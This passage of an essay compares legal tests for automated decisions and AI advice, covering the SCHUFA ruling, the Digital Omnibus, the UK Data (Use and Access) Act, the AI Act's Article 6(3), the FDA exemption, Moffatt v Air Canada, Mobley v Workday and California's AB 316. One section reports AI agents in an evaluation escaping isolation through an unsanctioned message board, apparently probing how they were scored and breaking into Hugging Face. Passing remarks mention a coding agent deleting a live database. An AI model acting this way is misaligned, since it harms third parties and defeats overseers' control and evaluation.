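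The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the effects, they relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The court held that producing a score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

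The judges also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant might get no explanation, because the agency wouldn't owe her one and the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The same court later held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data.

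Of Rashid's criteria, the ruling comes closest to causal efficacy, though the requirement of a significant effect also brings in moral salience. But the court considered how often lenders follow a low score, not how many refusals the score causes. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, and its loan officers would have refused 80 of them anyway after reading their payslips. The score changed 17 decisions, so the counterfactual test gives an effect of 17 percentage points, while a court following the SCHUFA ruling would look at the 97. The court's figure is much easier to obtain because it is in the bank's files, but it overstates the score's influence.

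Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the lender's behaviour. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* also concludes that a score's effect depends mainly on how lenders use it. An agency could therefore send the same score to two banks and have made a decision at the bank that nearly always follows it, but not at the bank whose officers often overrule it. Similarly, the harness determines whether the airline's cancellation call is a draft or a cancellation. To find out whether its scores count as decisions, an agency has to ask its customers how often they depart from them, but the judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

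### Changes to Article 22 in the EU and the UK

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the amendment would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a provision listing when companies may make them. It would also address whether an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract when an employee could have made it.

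National governments resisted the new structure. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that their first compromise appeared to drop it. A May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again worded the article as a right but kept the Commission's point about contracts, so a company could automate a decision even if a human could make it.

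None of this is law yet, so the existing article and the SCHUFA ruling still apply. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl expects it to have one in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The SCHUFA ruling would probably survive the amendment, because neither the Commission's proposal nor the May draft redefines "decision".

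The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if no human had "meaningful" involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026.

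The UK's rules on automated decisions are more permissive than the EU's. The CJEU treats Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban with exceptions, and the ban applies even if nobody complains. UK organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

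The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, although ministers can specify by regulation that certain cases do or don't qualify. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, updated its draft guidance on the new rules, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), on 31 March. The "meaningful" standard corresponds to the part of the autonomy criterion about who could refuse.

The same Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Suppose an officer confirms 300 automated refusals an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The officer has an opportunity to reject each one, so the refusals aren't entirely automated under this test. A court applying the general standard could easily find that the officer's involvement wasn't meaningful, especially since people readily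 approve requests out of habit.

### The AI Act's exemption for minor roles

The EU's AI Act applies to systems that advise as well as those that decide. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in SpringLex's annotated *Article 6 Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*, covers "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The strictest general requirements apply to high-risk systems, many of which fall under the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, credit, education and access to essential services.

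Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". To qualify, the system must meet at least one of the four conditions listed in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The examples below follow those in the Act's preamble.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Detecting duplicate applications |
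| It improves the result of something a person has already done | Improving the language of a finished document |
| It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review | Checking whether a teacher's marks depart from their usual pattern |
| It prepares material for an assessment | Translating or indexing the files that an assessor will read |

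The AI Act's exemption for preparatory tasks doesn't cover any listed system that profiles people. A score that estimates whether someone will repay a loan is profiling, so a credit agency can't claim the exemption by describing its score as preparation. This is consistent with the SCHUFA ruling, in which the judges refused to treat a credit score as merely preparatory.

The system's provider makes the first judgement about whether the exemption applies and must document its reasons before putting the system on the market. In May 2026 the European Commission issued its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* for consultation. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft says that human involvement alone cannot keep a system out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on what the system is for. Human involvement can still support an argument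 that the system has only a limited role. Angene (2026) notes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a recruitment tool may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice.

Borderline cases are likely to involve tools that seem minor. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?* lists summarising documents among the functions that may be exempt. Suppose a recruiter receives 200 applications, reads only the AI-written summaries and rejects 180 people. A candidate may be rejected because her summary left out her engineering degree. Summarising seems safely exempt only if the recruiter also reads the applications, and even then a summary's emphasis could affect the choice.

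Companies also can't avoid the rules by dividing a system into parts. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that the draft treats connected systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This includes AI agents that coordinate linked actions. If a provider used one agent to extract candidates' qualifications, another to compare them and a third to sort the results, it would have to assess all three together. This is much like adding up a hundred £10 payments before scoring them.

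The Act's phrase "materially influencing" resembles causal efficacy for mediated effects. However, the Act relies on the system's intended purpose, while the counterfactual test needs evidence of what the system did. The Act covers moral salience through its list of sensitive uses. An ordinary airline assistant isn't on that list, so the exemption is irrelevant to it, even when it cancels flights without asking.

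The EU has postponed the date when the requirements for the listed systems apply from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported the agreement on the new timetable in May, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. Providers therefore have time to classify their systems, but courts have had little opportunity to decide what counts as material influence.

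### Whether a clinician can check the recommendation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some programs that support clinical decisions. A program qualifies only if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
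3. It supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that it isn't meant to be what she primarily relies on.

Suppose a program reads the records of a patient with a penicillin allergy and lists three suitable antibiotics for her infection. It links to the guideline it used, shows which records it considered and warns that a kidney test is missing. Her doctor can check each of these, so the program probably isn't a device. A program that finds the infection by analysing her chest X-ray fails the first condition, even if it explains its results clearly. A program that gives the same list directly to the patient fails the third.

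The FDA's guidance describes what a professional needs for independent review, including the program's inputs, a plain account of how its algorithm works, and results from clinical validation. The FDA doesn't extend the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because a doctor may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation before acting. A reviewer can apply the same reasoning outside medicine. A passenger with 30 seconds to accept a new flight may be unable to check the fare rules, even with a link to them.

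In its 2022 guidance, the FDA generally treated a program that offered a single treatment, rather than a list of options, as outside the exemption. In January 2026, it said it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. This enforcement policy doesn't change the statute.

The change makes sense for a doctor who would find a list of unsuitable treatments distracting. But it also assumes that someone has correctly judged that only one treatment is suitable, and the developer is usually the first to make that judgement. If the program has missed an alternative, the doctor sees the same screen as when there is none. She may not notice the mistake even if she is shown the basis for the recommendation. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were less likely to keep a correct answer when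 they thought a source supported the AI system's wrong one.

Of all the legal tests, the FDA's is closest to the earlier rule for when advice has a causal effect, because both depend on whether the person receiving the advice can check it. But the FDA's test concerns how the developer intends professionals to use the software, rather than how they use it in practice. The European judges would have given a great deal of weight to a finding that doctors followed a program's recommendation 98% of the time without once opening the linked guideline.

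### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned advice that was plainly wrong. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page of the airline's rules, which said that they couldn't claim after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied for a refund, which Air Canada refused.

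The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called that "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot.

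Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, though people often describe it as binding Air Canada to its chatbot's promise. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and caused a loss because Moffatt reasonably relied on it. A contract claim would have required an enforceable promise. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fare paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees.

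The ruling conflicts with part of the earlier rule for advice, under which a link to the fare rules usually gives a passenger an adequate way to check. Air Canada pointed out that Moffatt had such a link, but Rivers found that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to double-check one part of its website against another. Being able to check a statement therefore doesn't always create a duty to check it. A reviewer could reasonably classify the chatbot's message as advice with a mediated effect even if a tribunal makes the airline pay for it.

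That isn't a contradiction, because Rivers didn't have to decide whether the chatbot had acted. Companies are liable for careless advice, so calling the chatbot's output advice would have given Air Canada no defence. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and a tribunal might decide differently if a chatbot displayed a prominent notice beside each answer stating that only the linked page counted. A disclaimer buried in the website's terms would presumably help much less.

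### When screening software takes part in hiring

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to handle applications, and he was rejected every time. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that it supplied software and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

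American anti-discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company was such an agent, because employers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting or advancing applicants. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency. In describing the software's alleged role, Lin distinguished between implementing an employer's criteria "in a rote way" and "participating in the decision-making process".

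One of the rejections reached Mobley at 1.50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that no person reviewed the application, though employers can also schedule messages. At this stage Judge Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true. In May 2025 she also provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminated against anyone.

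The difference between rote work and participation resembles Rashid's question about whether a system chooses the means. If an employer requires a nursing licence and the software rejects applicants without one, the employer has made the choice, and the software's maker looks more like the maker of a spreadsheet. When the employer asks for "the ten strongest candidates" and the software sets the criteria for strength, the software makes more of the choice, and its maker has a weaker claim to be only a supplier.

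As with the release of the 300 airline seats, the company that set the rule is still responsible even if the software had no discretion in applying it. If an employer programmed its software to reject every applicant over 50, the discrimination would be the employer's.

The judge's test is also less demanding than the one in the SCHUFA ruling, because software can participate in a decision without determining its outcome. If Workday's software recommended applicants and recruiters overruled it a third of the time, it would still have participated, but a European judge might doubt that the employers drew strongly on it.

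### A break-in by AI agents, and the defence California barred

OpenAI's agents were clearly acting, not advising, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, found in an August 2026 investigation that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

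California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The dispute is therefore more about what OpenAI should have expected and prevented than about whether the agents acted. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

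Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants from arguing, as a defence, that an AI system caused harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used a system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence that the system didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault.

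In California, an airline whose assistant cancelled the wrong flight couldn't defend itself by saying that the assistant had chosen the flight. It could still argue that no reasonable airline would have foreseen the mistake. That argument would be weak if the airline could have estimated 200 such mistakes a month, and stronger if an unknown fault in the model had produced an error nobody had seen before.

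The defence that AB 316 bars and the one it permits can rest on much the same facts. A developer could still say that its agents devised an attack by themselves and offer this as evidence that nobody could have foreseen it. The success of that argument would depend largely on whether there were earlier warnings. If the developer's logs showed agents exchanging messages outside their permitted channels a month before the attack, it would find it hard to call their later cooperation unforeseeable. The statute removes one way of creating a responsibility gap, but a plaintiff could still lose.

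It is also unclear how AB 316 would apply to the state's own suit, because the law refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the agents broke into a private company's systems. California may not need the law, because a claim that OpenAI failed to provide adequate safeguards is about decisions people made before the attack, and the agents' autonomy is not a defense to that claim.

### Reliance and reversibility

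Each legal test matches only part of Rashid's scheme. For each test, the table shows the closest criterion and the fact most likely to settle a dispute.

| Legal test | Nearest criterion | What usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 and SCHUFA | Causal efficacy, moral salience | Whether the user draws strongly on the output |
| UK data protection law | Autonomy | Whether a person had meaningful involvement |
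| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Causal efficacy, moral salience | Whether the system's purpose includes materially influencing a listed decision |
| FDA exemption | Causal efficacy of advice | Whether a clinician can review the basis |
| *Moffatt* | Causal efficacy of advice | Whether the customer reasonably relied on a careless statement |
| *Mobley* | Autonomy | Whether the software did more than apply the employer's criteria |
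| AB 316 | Autonomy | Nothing, because autonomy is no defence |

None of these tests requires an output to score highly on all four criteria. A fixed rule that automatically cuts off a frail customer's heating could fall under Article 22, because it uses her payment records and affects her significantly. The result under European law here matches that of the gate on causal efficacy rather than that of the all-must-pass rule.

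The largest difference concerns reliance. When a harness runs a tool call immediately, nobody relies on it, and the causal question is what changed. Lawyers ask how a person used an output if it reached that person first, but "reliance" can mean different things. The European judges considered how heavily lenders depend on a score. The Canadian tribunal considered whether one customer's trust was reasonable. The FDA considers whether a developer intends clinicians to depend mainly on its software.

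These tests can give different answers for the same output. Suppose a medical program displays its sources, doctors accept 98% of its recommendations, and one recommendation is wrong. The program could qualify for the FDA's exemption because doctors can review its recommendations. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the high acceptance rate would suggest that the program is effectively deciding. Whether a particular doctor was right to trust the wrong recommendation would depend on what she knew about the patient and how obvious the mistake was. A reviewer who writes only that "the doctor relied on the program" hasn't recorded enough to answer any of these questions.

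Reversibility has almost no effect on whether a legal test applies. A bank's refusal of a loan can still be a decision under Article 22 even if the bank later approves the loan after a complaint. Reversibility matters afterwards, when the applicant asks for human intervention or a court chooses a remedy. Moffatt's loss was easy to compensate with money, which affected the remedies available to the tribunal but not whether the airline was responsible.

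When the Commission adds new uses to the AI Act's high-risk list, it must consider under Article 7 how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome. It can't treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Once a use is on the list, though, a provider can't get a system exempted under Article 6(3) just by adding an undo button.

Keeping the right to contest a decision separate from the definition of a decision avoids the loop in the all-must-pass rule, under which adding a safeguard removes the requirement to have it.

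These legal tests are little help in identifying irreversible acts that aren't decisions about a person. When a coding agent deletes a company's live database, Article 22 is mostly irrelevant, the AI Act's list may not cover the agent, and no clinician or job applicant is involved. The company can sue for its losses, but damages don't restore records that exist nowhere else. Because none of the tests covers backups or undo periods, a reviewer who wants to prevent such a loss has to ask about them before the agent gets access.
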